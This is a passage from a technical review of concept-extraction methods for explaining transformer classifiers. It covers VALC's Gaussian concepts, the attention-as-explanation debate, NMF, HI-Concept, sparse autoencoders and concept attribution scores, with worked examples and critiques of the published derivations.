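If this document were the entire dataset, the remaining updates would move the centres to 1.10 and 2.99 and cut the variances to 0.20 and 0.02. Each concept is converging on a single word, and further passes would shrink the variances towards zero. Real datasets can have the same problem. M10, a collection of very short scientific texts that Wang and colleagues use, has 8,355 documents averaging 5.9 words, or fewer than 500 words for each of the 100 concepts. A full covariance in 768 dimensions has about 295,000 distinct entries, far too many to estimate from 500 words.

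VALC therefore adds a prior that pulls every mean towards a common value and keeps the covariances from collapsing. The denominator of the smoothed covariance formula subtracts the number of concepts, whereas the standard result subtracts the number of dimensions. This is probably a notation error, but anyone who reimplements the method should correct it.

The example also shows that the editing weights xₖ for additivity differ from the concept shares. VALC finds the editing weights separately, by choosing the non-negative weights summing to one that bring ∑ₖ xₖμₖ closest to the embedding. For the word at 1, they are (0.75, 0.25), since 0.25 × 4 = 1. The second concept has a 2% share of this word in the explanation but a weight of 25% in the edit. Subtracting the first concept leaves the embedding unchanged, because that concept's centre is at 0.

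### Which objective the updates maximize

The count wⱼ in the published rule for φ has no effect. It is the same for every concept, so it cancels when the shares are scaled to sum to one. Maximizing the published bound gives a different rule. The terms that contain φⱼₖ are

φⱼₖ[Ψ(γₖ) − Ψ(∑ᵢ γᵢ)] + wⱼ φⱼₖ log N(eⱼ; μₖ, Σₖ) − φⱼₖ log φⱼₖ

Setting the derivative to zero, with the shares constrained to sum to one, gives

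φⱼₖ ∝ exp[Ψ(γₖ) − Ψ(∑ᵢ γᵢ) + wⱼ log N(eⱼ; μₖ, Σₖ)]

Here the count multiplies the log density and does not cancel. The rule for γ changes in the opposite direction. The count appears only in the third term of the bound, which does not involve γ, so the maximum is at γₖ = αₖ + ∑ⱼ φⱼₖ, without wⱼ. The rules for μ and Σ do follow from the bound as published. In the example, the two versions give:

| | Published updates | Updates derived from the published bound |
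|---|---|---|
| Shares of the word at 1 | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.88, 0.12 |
| Shares of the word at 3 | 0.02, 0.98 | 0.002, 0.998 |
| γ | 1.52, 2.48 | 1.88, 2.12 |
| Document mix | 0.38, 0.62 | 0.47, 0.53 |

All four published rules follow from a different weighting of the bound, which multiplies every term for word j by wⱼ, including log p(zⱼ | θ) and log q(zⱼ). wⱼ then cancels in φ and appears in γ. For whole-number counts, this is the ordinary bound for a document in which word j occurs wⱼ times and each occurrence draws its own concept. In the published bound, the word draws one concept and repeats its embedding wⱼ times.

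The published algorithm is therefore coherent, though it optimizes a slightly different model from the one described in the text. In 768 dimensions, an embedding's log densities under two concepts will usually differ by far more than the 4 in the example, so φ should be close to 0 or 1 in both versions. In practice, the versions differ in γ, because attention directly changes a document's mix only in the published updates.

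Earlier work by Gebru and colleagues handled weighted data more explicitly. They also start from the idea of "observing x w times", but note that a Gaussian raised to a power is not a probability distribution, because it does not integrate to one. They replace it with a proper Gaussian of covariance Σ/w, so a point with a higher weight is expected to lie closer to the Gaussian's centre. The weight then affects which cluster the point joins. *Multimodal Continuous Visual Attention Mechanisms* (2021) uses attention as the weights in a Gaussian mixture, as VALC does, but applies the mixture to the positions of image regions.

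### Attention as a measure of relevance

VALC's document mix relies on attention to measure how much each word matters, a use researchers have disputed since 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based importance scores, and that very different attention weights could produce equivalent predictions.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that whether attention is an explanation depends on what counts as one. They proposed four tests, which included replacing the learned weights with uniform ones, measuring how much the weights vary between training runs, and training a model to reach the same predictions with different attention. They found such adversarial models, but the models' attention weights did poorly in a further test that used them as fixed weights in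 a simpler model. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the earlier results had not ruled out attention as an explanation, but they did not show that it is one.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) raises a more practical objection. If the goal is a faithful importance score for each input word, there is no clear reason to prefer attention to methods designed to compute one, such as integrated gradients. LACOAT uses such a method to select words. VALC could use one in place of attention, because its update rules accept any non-negative counts.

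Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, considered only tasks where attention correlates with feature importance, and tested whether showing attention to people increased their trust in the model and reliance on it. They concluded from their experiments that attention does not work as an explanation even for these tasks. This is evidence about attention's usefulness to people and leaves open whether it is faithful. The survey *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) advises great care in drawing conclusions from attention patterns, and another survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), predicts that the debate will not end soon.

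Wiegreffe and Pinter worked with recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word. Attention is even harder to interpret in BERT, because embeddings mix information across words. For example, [CLS] may attend strongly to "located" because its embedding carries information from "reached".

Jain and Wallace's second finding is more worrying for VALC, because two attention patterns that lead to the same prediction can still produce different document mixes. In the worked example, swapping the two counts changes the mix from (0.38, 0.62) to (0.62, 0.38), while both embeddings stay the same. The concepts themselves are less affected, since they summarize words from the whole dataset.

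Wang and colleagues also defend the attention counts on the grounds that BERT gives little attention to stop words such as "the" and "a". They offer a proof that attention counts lead to better concepts than equal counts when stop words are noise. The proof works if all content words share one weight and all stop words share a lower one. The general version, in which weights vary within each group, assumes that parameters closer to the best overall fit also fit better under every weighting of the content words. This is false for Gaussians, because if one word has all the weight, the best fit is centred on that word's embedding.

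The general claim can fail, as a small example shows. Two content words are at 0 and 4, and two stop words are at the same positions. Equal weights give a mean of 2, which is correct for the content words. If the content words instead have weights of 1/2 and 1/4, and the stop words 1/4 and 0, in the same order, the weights satisfy the stated conditions but the mean moves to 1. Treating stop words as noise is also doubtful for entailment, where "not" or "all" can decide the answer.

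### What the theorem guarantees

Wang and colleagues' main theorem concerns the fourth property. It states that

L ≤ I(e; θ, z) − H(e)

where I is the mutual information between a document's embeddings and its concepts, and H(e) is the entropy of the embeddings, a measure of their total uncertainty. The language model is fixed, so H(e) is a constant. From this, Wang and colleagues conclude that maximizing L is equivalent to maximizing the mutual information.

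Maximizing L need not maximize the mutual information, because the inequality only gives a lower bound of L + H(e). Suppose one fit has a lower bound of 3 and actual mutual information of 10, and another has a lower bound of 4 and actual mutual information of 5. Maximizing L selects the second, even though its mutual information is lower. The value of the bound is also hard to know because the entropy of the data is often unknown, as *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) notes of this standard bound.

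Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017) show in *Fixing a Broken ELBO* how much the two objectives can differ. They write the negative of the bound as D + R. The distortion D measures how badly the hidden variable predicts the data, and the rate R measures how far the inferred distribution of that variable departs from its prior. Mutual information lies between H − D and R. Two models with the same D + R have the same bound, even if one relies heavily on its hidden variable and the other does not use it.

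In one experiment, they generated data from a hidden variable with two values, which carried 0.5 nats of information about each observation (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A model trained on the usual bound reproduced the data almost perfectly, but its hidden variable had a rate of only 0.0002 nats. The same model, trained to reach a rate of 0.5 nats, recovered the two original groups. The claimed equivalence is false in general, but VALC is unlikely to fail so completely. The model in the experiment was flexible enough to describe the data without its hidden variable, whereas VALC has one Gaussian per concept and needs several concepts to fit embeddings that form several groups.

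The proof also writes L as the expected log likelihood of the embeddings plus E[log q(θ, z)], then drops the second term on the mistaken grounds that it cannot be positive. The mix θ is continuous, so its density can exceed one, unlike the probabilities of a discrete variable such as z. With 100 concepts, the flat Dirichlet distribution has a density of 99! everywhere, and any other distribution over the mixes has a higher average log density. E[log q(θ)] is therefore at least log 99!, or about 359. Each word can lower the total by at most log 100, or about 4.6, so the dropped term is greater than 300 for an M10 document of six words.

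The proof is easy to repair. The bound as defined is the log likelihood term minus a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior. This divergence is never negative, whether the variables are continuous or discrete, so dropping it is valid. The theorem then follows from the standard bound on mutual information.

However, that argument requires the likelihood to be a proper probability density, which it is not when counts are fractional. For example, a standard Gaussian raised to the power 0.5 integrates to about 2.24. The theorem therefore holds when every count is 1. With attention counts, it needs a correction that depends on the counts and covariances and changes during training.

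### Information about the embeddings and about the prediction

Even a perfect version of the theorem would concern only the embeddings, because the model's prediction does not appear in the theorem or the bound. Wang and colleagues nevertheless write that the fourth property also connects the concepts to the model's predictions.

Concepts can be informative about embeddings without being informative about predictions. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates. The first is close to +10 or −10 depending on the topic, and the second is close to +1 or −1 depending on whether two sentences match. All four combinations are equally common, and the prediction head uses only the second coordinate. Two Gaussian concepts fitted to these embeddings will separate the topics, because that division accounts for most of the variance. A word's concept then carries one bit of information about its embedding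 and none about the prediction.

How often this happens depends on the task. Durrani and colleagues found clusters tied to the labels in sentiment models but not in entailment models, so the risk is probably greater for entailment. VALC's example concepts for paraphrase and similarity are topics such as politics and national security, as one would expect from a method that follows the largest differences between words. Maximum information is also a questionable goal, because an exact copy of the input has the greatest possible information about it, as Alemi and colleagues point out, but would explain nothing.

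*Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers* (Wang, Tan and Wang, 2024), from the same group, addresses the omission in PACE, a parallel method for explaining vision transformers. These models divide an image into patches and treat them much as BERT treats words. PACE keeps VALC's structure and adds two terms to the bound. The first rewards concepts from which a linear model can predict the transformer's label. The second rewards similar concepts for an image and a slightly altered copy of it.

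For a discrete label, the usual bound shows that optimizing the first of these terms raises a lower limit on the information that concepts carry about the prediction. VALC lacks this guarantee. PACE's rule for φ also keeps the attention weight inside the exponent, whereas the weight cancels in VALC's rule. However, the proof of PACE's theorem repeats the step about the sign of the log density.

With 100 concepts, a logistic regression on PACE's image-level explanations recovered the transformer's predicted label for 80% of flower images, 50% of cars and 56% of birds. The best of five other methods reached 57%, 50% and 49%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because PACE uses the predicted label as an input to infer the concepts. PACE divides the label's effect on each patch by the number of patches, which is over 100, so the advantage may be small. A concept can also carry information about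 a prediction even if the model did not use it.

### Other Gaussian concepts, 2024 to 2026

*Beyond Single Concept Vector* (2024) trains a linear classifier for the same concept on each of several datasets and fits a Gaussian to the resulting concept vectors, which differ slightly. The spread of this Gaussian represents variation in the estimated direction of the concept, whereas the spread of a Gaussian in VALC represents variation among the words that belong to the concept.

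*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026), by a different group, is the closest current successor to VALC's approach. It fits up to 32,000 Gaussians to the internal vectors of the text-generating models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Its method, a mixture of factor analyzers, restricts each covariance to ten main directions plus noise. For vectors as long as BERT's, this would need about 7,700 numbers per concept, plus a noise term that all concepts share, instead of 295,000. The training set had 100 million vectors, which avoided the data shortage that VALC faces on small datasets.

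Some of the resulting Gaussians were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in various contexts, and others covered broad themes such as films. Neighbouring Gaussians often had related meanings, and a complex concept such as emotion spanned several. This counts against VALC's assumption that each concept is a single Gaussian. In tests that intervened on the models, the method located task-relevant information better than a strong supervised baseline on five of eight tasks. Moving a vector towards a Gaussian's centre also steered the generated text better in most settings than using features from a sparse autoencoder, which represents a vector as a sum of a few learned directions.

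These results support Gaussian regions as a unit of analysis, but the vectors came from general text, and the method uses neither attention counts nor document mixes. *MAxBench* (2026) includes the same kind of mixture in a benchmark for recovering known concepts. For each concept, it selects the Gaussian whose average share is highest on examples of the concept relative to other examples, which directly tests whether a Gaussian corresponds to a concept people already have a name for.

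*Concepts Are Distributions* (November 2026) tests whether the covariance matters. It stores each visual concept as a Gaussian, generates artificial image tokens from it and inserts them into a model that answers questions about images. When the mean came from one concept and the covariance from another, the model named the covariance's concept 35% of the time and the mean's concept 23%. If something similar holds for text, VALC doesn't use much of the information it learns. It estimates a covariance for every concept, but it picks the words that represent the concept by their distance to the mean and subtracts only the mean in its edits.

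## Concepts as directions: matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders

Another family of methods treats a concept as a direction in embedding space, rather than as a cluster or Gaussian whose members lie near its centre. These methods express each embedding as a weighted sum of concept directions, so one vector can contain several concepts in different amounts. This suits the [CLS] vector, which represents a whole input.

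### Factoring a matrix of activations

Suppose n texts go through a model and their vectors from one layer become the rows of a matrix A, with n rows and p columns. Factoring A into r concepts means finding two smaller matrices such that

A ≈ U Wᵀ

Each column of W gives one concept's direction, and each row of U gives the strength of every concept in one text. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) minimises ½‖A − UWᵀ‖², half the sum of the squared errors, while allowing no negative entries in U or W. Concepts therefore cannot cancel one another, so many strengths end up at or near zero.

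The example in the table uses three excerpts from film reviews and a layer with three neurons. NMF with two concepts gives the strengths in the third column. The last column comes from singular value decomposition (SVD), which allows negative numbers and requires perpendicular directions.

| Excerpt | Activations | NMF strengths | SVD strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The whole cast is superb" | (2, 4, 0) | 2, 0 | 3.8, 2.4 |
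| "I laughed all the way through" | (0, 1, 3) | 0, 1 | 2.4, −2.1 |
| "A fine cast in a very funny film" | (1, 3, 3) | 1, 1 | 4.3, −0.9 |

The NMF directions are (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 3), which a reader would probably call "acting" and "humour". The third excerpt's activation vector is the sum of the two. SVD reproduces the activations equally well, but its first direction is strong in all three excerpts and its second is roughly acting minus humour, so neither is easy to name.

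The NMF solution in this example is unique, apart from the order of the concepts and their scale (doubling a direction and halving its strengths leaves their product unchanged). NMF does not always have a unique solution. If both directions had only positive entries, two directions slightly further apart would fit just as well, and the pair the algorithm returned could depend on its starting values.

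Principal component analysis (PCA) is SVD after subtracting the average vector, so it finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose strengths are statistically independent. *TaCo* (2023) applies SVD, PCA and ICA to a transformer's final embeddings. *Emergent Symbolic Structure in Health Foundation Models* (2026) notes that computing the strengths for a new vector takes a single matrix multiplication with PCA or ICA, whereas NMF requires solving a small least-squares problem with non-negative unknowns.

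### COCKATIEL

Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *COCKATIEL*, brought NMF from image models to fine-tuned RoBERTa classifiers. NMF requires that A contain no negative numbers, but a transformer's embeddings do contain them. COCKATIEL therefore adds a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, after the first layer of the prediction head and factors its output. Poché and colleagues, who ranked NMF first among the extraction methods they compared, likewise had to fine-tune versions of DistilBERT and T5 with positive embeddings. NMF is therefore post hoc only for a model that already has a non-negative layer. If a ReLU is added to an existing classifier and the classifier is retrained, the explanation describes a slightly different model.

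COCKATIEL factors one class at a time. It takes the texts that the model assigned to that class, cuts them into excerpts and runs each excerpt through the model. Jourdan and colleagues considered whole texts, sentences of at least six words, and clauses, and rejected single words as too unfocused. A concept counts as present in an excerpt if its strength there is in the top 10% for that concept. A separate step scores each concept's importance by varying the strengths and measuring how the output changes. Excerpts are awkward to use for sentence-pair tasks, because a paraphrase model expects two sentences and a lone clause is unlike anything in its training data. Using whole pairs would avoid this problem, but each pair would probably contain several concepts.

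To show which words express a concept, COCKATIEL removes a word, recomputes the concept's strength and records the drop. The published formula fits each concept on its own instead of all of them together. In the example above, both directions use the second neuron, so the formula would give the excerpt about the cast a humour strength of 0.4, although NMF gave it 0. Removing a word about acting could therefore appear to reduce the humour.

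Jourdan and colleagues trained a model only to predict whether a beer review's overall rating was above 3 out of 5. They then checked whether its concepts matched passages in 994 reviews that people had marked as being about appearance, aroma, palate or taste. With 20 concepts, the average F1 was 47.0, compared with 40.9 for the best of five methods that build the explanation into the model. Recall was much higher (58.4 against 39.7) and precision slightly lower (40.6 against 43.8).

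The model had apparently separated aspects of a beer that its training labels did not cover. However, Jourdan and colleagues picked the concept with the highest F1 for each aspect on the same annotated reviews they used for evaluation, which inflates the scores. The test also measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

### HI-Concept: training concepts to change the output

Like VALC, NMF and its relatives fit the activations rather than the prediction. *Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that concept methods therefore tend to find features that merely correlate with the prediction. For example, if a negative film review contains the phrase "hot mess", a method might explain the negative prediction with a "weather" concept because "hot" often occurs with "mess", even though removing that concept would not change the prediction.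 An earlier version of the work, *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Joty and colleagues, 2023), compares this to ice cream and sunburn, which both increase in hot weather, although banning ice cream would not prevent sunburn.

Their method, HI-Concept, extends ConceptSHAP, a concept method from 2020. It cuts the model into φ, which produces an internal vector, and ψ, which turns that vector into class probabilities. Each concept is a learned vector cᵢ, and its strength is the dot product φ(x) · cᵢ, set to zero if it falls below a threshold. A small two-layer network g then rebuilds φ(x) from the list of strengths, p(x). Training minimizes

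L = L_rec + L_reg + λₑL_enc + λ_c L_cau

- L_rec is the cross-entropy between the model's original probabilities and those it gives for the rebuilt vector, ψ(g(p(x))).
- L_reg rewards concept vectors that point towards actual examples and penalizes concept vectors that resemble one another.
- L_enc is the mean squared difference between φ(x) and g(p(x)).
- L_cau is minus the total change in the output probabilities when a concept's strength is set to zero, so minimizing it maximizes the change.

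ConceptSHAP's loss has only the terms L_rec and L_reg. The weight λ_c was between 1 and 3, and λₑ was 1. During training, the method removes randomly chosen concepts according to the description of the loss, but removes the concept most similar to the input according to the experimental settings, so anyone reimplementing it would have to try both.

Zhao and colleagues extracted ten concepts from the layer before the output. The table gives their results for fine-tuned BERT on film reviews (IMDB) and news topics (AG News). "Kept" is the share of predictions that stay the same when the rebuilt vector replaces the original. "Effect" is the average change in that share, in percentage points, from removing one concept.

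| Method | IMDB: kept | IMDB: effect | AG News: kept | AG News: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 98.7% | 1.0 | 86.8% | 7.2 |
| PCA | 96.7% | 0.02 | 99.8% | 0.01 |
| ConceptSHAP | 95.8% | 0.06 | 93.5% | 4.4 |
| HI-Concept | 93.0% | 9.0 | 99.9% | 10.5 |

Without L_cau, the effect on AG News fell from 10.5 to 3.0 points, while the share of predictions kept barely changed. On the text-generating model Llama-7B, the effect rose from 2.8 points with ConceptSHAP to 27.8 with HI-Concept. This comparison overstates HI-Concept's advantage, because ConceptSHAP's rebuilt vectors kept only 17% of Llama's predictions, so accuracy was already too low to fall much further.

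The argument about correlation is sound, but the remedy, L_cau, rewards large effects measured through g, which is trained at the same time and can learn to exaggerate them. Suppose a sentiment model bases its prediction on a single number in its [CLS] vector. Two concepts could both detect a high value of that number, and g could learn to rebuild a "positive" vector only when both are present. Removing either concept would then flip the prediction, so both would count as influential, although the model uses only one feature. L_reg discourages near-identical concept vectors but does not rule this out.

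Zhao and colleagues added concepts back one at a time, in order of importance, and interpreted the gradual recovery of accuracy as a sign that every concept matters. But for T5 on news articles, the five most important concepts recovered none of the predictions, six recovered 50% and seven recovered 99%. Here g's predictions seem to depend on a particular combination of concepts, so the effect of removing one concept is a poor measure of what it contributes by itself.

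They also asked people to guess BERT's classification of 100 news articles. Accuracy was 72.5% from the text alone, 68.5% with ConceptSHAP's highlighted words and keywords, and 80.5% with HI-Concept's. Participants had already seen each article once when they judged it with its explanation. Poché and colleagues withhold explanations at this stage of their own tests because an explanation can give away the answer. Topic keywords could easily give away a topic classifier's answer.

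### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also represents a vector as a sum of directions, but it usually has more directions than the vector has dimensions. The motivation is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. If only a few features are active at a time, a larger dictionary of directions may separate them.

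For an embedding h, the SAE computes strengths z and a reconstruction ĥ:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the concept directions, which this literature calls features, and σ is usually a ReLU. The standard loss, as in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), is

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the strengths. This penalty pushes most strengths to zero, but it also shrinks the others. If an embedding consists of 3 units along one direction of length 1, the loss is (3 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 3 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the SAE reports a strength of 2.5, and a feature with a true strength below 0.5 vanishes. The TopK variant avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths for each input.

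Researchers usually train SAEs on millions of word embeddings from general text. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues adapted SAEs to fine-tuned classifiers in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025). They trained their ClassifSAE on the classification dataset itself, which has 10,000 to 100,000 texts, using one vector per text (the [CLS] vector for BERT). ClassifSAE adds two terms to the loss of a TopK SAE.

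The first addition is a small classifier that must reproduce the model's predicted label from a chosen subset of the features. This pushes the information relevant to the label into that subset, which alone serves as the list of concepts. The remaining features help with reconstruction.

The second is a penalty on features that are active too often, with a target rate of 10%. In a batch of 100 texts, each feature's ten strongest activations are exempt, and the training loss grows with the sum of the rest. Le Bail and colleagues added the penalty because some features responded to a very large part of the dataset and were strongly correlated with each other.

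They compared five methods on seven models and four datasets (news topics, film reviews, offensive tweets and tweet sentiment), with 20 concepts each. These are the averages for BERT:

| Method | Predictions kept | Labels flipped | Coherence | Texts per concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 99.5% | 2.5% | 0.01 | 100% |
| ConceptSHAP | 96.5% | 6.6% | 0.25 | 38% |
| HI-Concept | 99.3% | 29.7% | 0.18 | 39% |
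| TopK SAE | 97.4% | 2.0% | 0.31 | 20% |
| ClassifSAE | 97.7% | 9.9% | 0.45 | 10% |

"Labels flipped" is the share of predictions that change when one concept is removed, among texts where that concept is active. "Coherence" is how similar those texts are to one another, measured with a separate sentence encoder on a standardized scale.

Le Bail and colleagues conclude that current methods trade influence on the prediction against interpretability. They note that HI-Concept's lead in flipped labels is expected, since its training rewards nearly the same quantity. But on Llama 3.1 8B, removing a ClassifSAE concept flipped 17.6% of labels, compared with 7.3% for HI-Concept. The plain TopK SAE's low figure on BERT matters more, because it suggests that an SAE trained only to reconstruct the [CLS] vector yields features with little individual effect on the prediction.

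Both of ClassifSAE's strengths in the table depend on choices that favour topics. The coherence score is high when the texts share a subject, so a concept such as negation, which can occur in texts about anything, would score poorly even if it were clear. A target activation rate of 10% makes sense for subtopics of the news, but "the two sentences match" should be active in every paraphrase pair, and the penalty would discourage using a single feature for it. All four datasets consist of single texts. A paraphrase or entailment model, which takes pairs of texts, would probably need a higher target.

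### SAEfarer and the model's mistakes

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, use SAE features to look for patterns in a classifier's errors. Their tool, SAEfarer, works with every word of a text instead of one vector per text. For a BERT model that sorts news into four topics, they trained an SAE that expands 768 numbers into 6,144 features, with eight active at a time. Some features were quite specific, such as those for mentions of two Nintendo games consoles or for the first number in a sports score.

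SAEfarer ranks the 6,144 features because there are too many for a person to read. For each feature, it collects the texts in which at least one word activates that feature and counts the model's right and wrong answers among them. A user can then find, for example, which features most often accompany science and technology articles that the model misclassifies as business news. This could be useful for entailment, to find which features accompany false answers of "entailed".

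A feature's high error rate should be checked against the number of texts in which the feature is active, because a high rate over few texts can arise by chance. If a model is wrong on 10% of texts and a feature is active in only five, the probability that the model is wrong on three or more of those five by chance is a little under 1%. Among 1,000 such features, about nine would have an observed error rate of at least 60%. SAEfarer shows how often each feature activates, which helps users discount these cases.

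Weak activations cause another problem, because the ranking counts them the same as strong ones. One feature responded most strongly to nuclear weapons, but its weaker activations concerned international conflict in general. Another responded to the Space Shuttle and, more weakly, to "shuttled" in a story unrelated to space. A label based on the strongest examples would be wrong for many of the texts that the ranking counts.

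In a pilot study, five doctoral students each explored the news classifier for 30 minutes. They found the rankings helpful, but some doubted the quality of the SAE because they could not interpret certain features or reproduce their behaviour with test sentences. Some also found features with high error rates where the model's confusion seemed reasonable, but they could not tell from the short snippets on screen whether the model or the dataset's label was wrong. Kerrigan and colleagues state that their rankings show only correlation, so SAEfarer is open to the objection that Zhao and colleagues raised against earlier concept methods. The hypotheses it produces about errors still need to be tested by ablation.

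### Dictionary size and random seeds

The number of concepts affects which concepts a method finds. In HI-Concept, concepts had the largest effects on the output when their number was close to the number of classes, while using more concepts reproduced the predictions better, up to a point. In SAEs, a general feature in a small dictionary may split into several specific ones in a larger one. A specific feature can also replace a general one on some inputs. For example, a feature for the word "lion" may activate on "lion" in place of a feature for words beginning with L, so the general feature has exceptions that its label omits.

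The features an SAE learns also depend on the random seed used to initialize training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in this seed and matched their features. They counted a feature as shared if its counterpart had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. By this measure, 42% of 32,768 features were shared for Pythia-160M, a small language model, and 30% of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Some features without a counterpart were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a clear label does not show that another training run would find the same feature.

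Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing the unstable features had little effect on GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable features. The unstable features tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. More training reduced their share to about 8%, where it levelled off.

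Unstable features from different runs occupied much the same region of the space, but each run divided that region differently. SAEs with the older ‖z‖₁ penalty had almost no unstable features, but their reconstructions were worse. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that SAEs can behave alike without having reproducible features.

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic explanations of the SAE features could still score well, but almost none of the features were stable across seeds, so retraining with different seeds is an informative check. These studies used general language models and much larger dictionaries than the 20 concepts of ClassifSAE, so the percentages may not carry over to a fine-tuned BERT. The check still applies there, and takes minutes for a small SAE on [CLS] vectors.

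### Interference between concepts

Directions that outnumber the dimensions cannot all be perpendicular, so some must overlap. Researchers usually measure this interference by the angle between two directions. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that the angle is not enough, because two overlapping concepts that never occur together do not interfere. They define the effective interference between concepts i and j as

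Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ

Here ρᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, πᵢⱼ is the share of inputs in which both concepts are active, and Mᵢⱼ is the average product of their strengths in those inputs. If two concepts have a cosine of 0.5 and are both active in 10% of inputs, with an average product of 4, their effective interference is 0.5 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.2. The interference is zero if the concepts are never active together, even if their cosine is 0.9.

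The quantity comes from the squared length of the reconstructed vector. Suppose two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.5 and both concepts have a strength of 2. The squared length of their sum is 2² + 2² + 2 × 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 12. Each concept contributes 4, and their overlap contributes the other 4. If the cosine is negative, the overlap makes the sum shorter.

Costa and Tolooshams measured this in four types of SAE trained on Pythia-160M. In the usual design, where the encoder and decoder have separate weights, the positive and negative overlap terms together made up roughly 40% to 50% of the squared length. They partly cancelled, leaving a net contribution of 15% to 25%. When the encoder and decoder had to share weights, training made the directions of concepts that occur together more nearly perpendicular. With separate weights, the encoder could separate the concepts' strengths even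 though their directions still overlapped.

These sizes describe how a vector is put together, not how good an explanation is. Costa and Tolooshams state that interference does not determine whether a concept is interpretable or affects the output. How interference affects a concept explanation of the [CLS] vector depends on the calculation. BERT's prediction head is linear up to the final conversion into probabilities, so its score for a class splits exactly into one contribution per concept plus a constant, however much the directions overlap.

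Two common ways to ablate a concept can lead to different conclusions about whether it mattered. In the example with a cosine of 0.5, subtracting the first concept's direction times its strength leaves the second concept intact. Deleting everything along the first direction instead removes 3 units, one of which comes from the second concept.

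## Scoring and naming the concepts

Once researchers have extracted a set of concepts, they still need to determine which ones contributed to a given prediction and what to call them. A concept can be strong in an embedding without affecting the prediction, so *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) applies existing attribution methods to concept strengths instead of pixels or words.

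### Gradient times input

Let uᵢ be the strength of concept i in one input and vᵢ its direction. The embedding is rebuilt as ∑ᵢ uᵢvᵢ and goes into g, the rest of the model, which gives the score of one class. Gradient times input is then

φᵢ = uᵢ × ∂g/∂uᵢ

Suppose g is linear, with weights (1, 1) and a constant of −5. Concept A has the direction (1, 0) and a strength of 4, and concept B has the direction (1, 2) and a strength of 1. The rebuilt embedding is 4 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 2) = (5, 2), and its score is 5 + 2 − 5 = 2. Each unit of A adds 1 to the score and each unit of B adds 3, so

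score = u_A + 3u_B − 5

Gradient times input gives 4 for A and 3 for B. These numbers are exact, because they and the constant add up to the score, and removing either concept lowers the score by its number, whether or not the other is present. Kim and colleagues based their concept scores on the gradient alone, which would rank B first because it ignores how much of each concept is present.

Fel and colleagues proved that with a linear head, removing concepts in descending order of gradient times input gives the lowest possible score at every step. Three other methods produce the same order: integrated gradients, removing one concept at a time, and RISE, which averages the output over random masks that leave the concept intact. RISE's values are not contributions, though, and in the example they are 0.5 and 0. The proof uses only algebra, so it also holds for text models, although all the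 experiments used image classifiers.

The scores explain the rebuilt embedding, which may differ from the real one. If the real embedding were (5, 3), its score would be 3, and the extra point would not belong to any concept. The meaning of "removed" depends on how the concepts were found. A strength of zero means that the concept is absent with NMF, but present in an average amount with PCA or ICA as Poché and colleagues implement them, because those two methods first subtract the average embedding.

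A paraphrase classifier computes a score for each of its two labels, and only the difference between the scores determines the prediction. A concept that adds 3 to both scores does not change the prediction, so it is safer to apply the formula to the difference.

### When the head is not linear

RoBERTa's prediction head has a hidden layer, and cutting any model further down leaves more non-linear computation in g. To see what changes, add a small interaction term to the example:

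score = u_A + 3u_B + 0.5 × u_A × u_B − 5

The new term adds 0.5 × 4 × 1 = 2, which raises the score of the same input from 2 to 4. Gradient times input now gives A a score of 4 × 1.5 = 6 and B a score of 1 × 5 = 5. Their sum is 11, but the concepts raised the input's score by only 9, from −5 to 4, because each concept gets full credit for the 2 points that required both.

Shapley values divide those 2 points by averaging each concept's effect over every order in which the concepts can be added. A adds 4 if it comes first and 6 if it comes after B, an average of 5. B adds 3 if it comes first and 5 if it comes after A, an average of 4. The two averages sum to the full 9. Integrated gradients happen to give the same two numbers here.

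The methods' scores differ more when concepts can replace one another. If either of two concepts is enough to produce a prediction, removing just one changes nothing, so a removal test gives both a score of zero. Shapley values split the whole effect equally between them.

### ConceptSHAP

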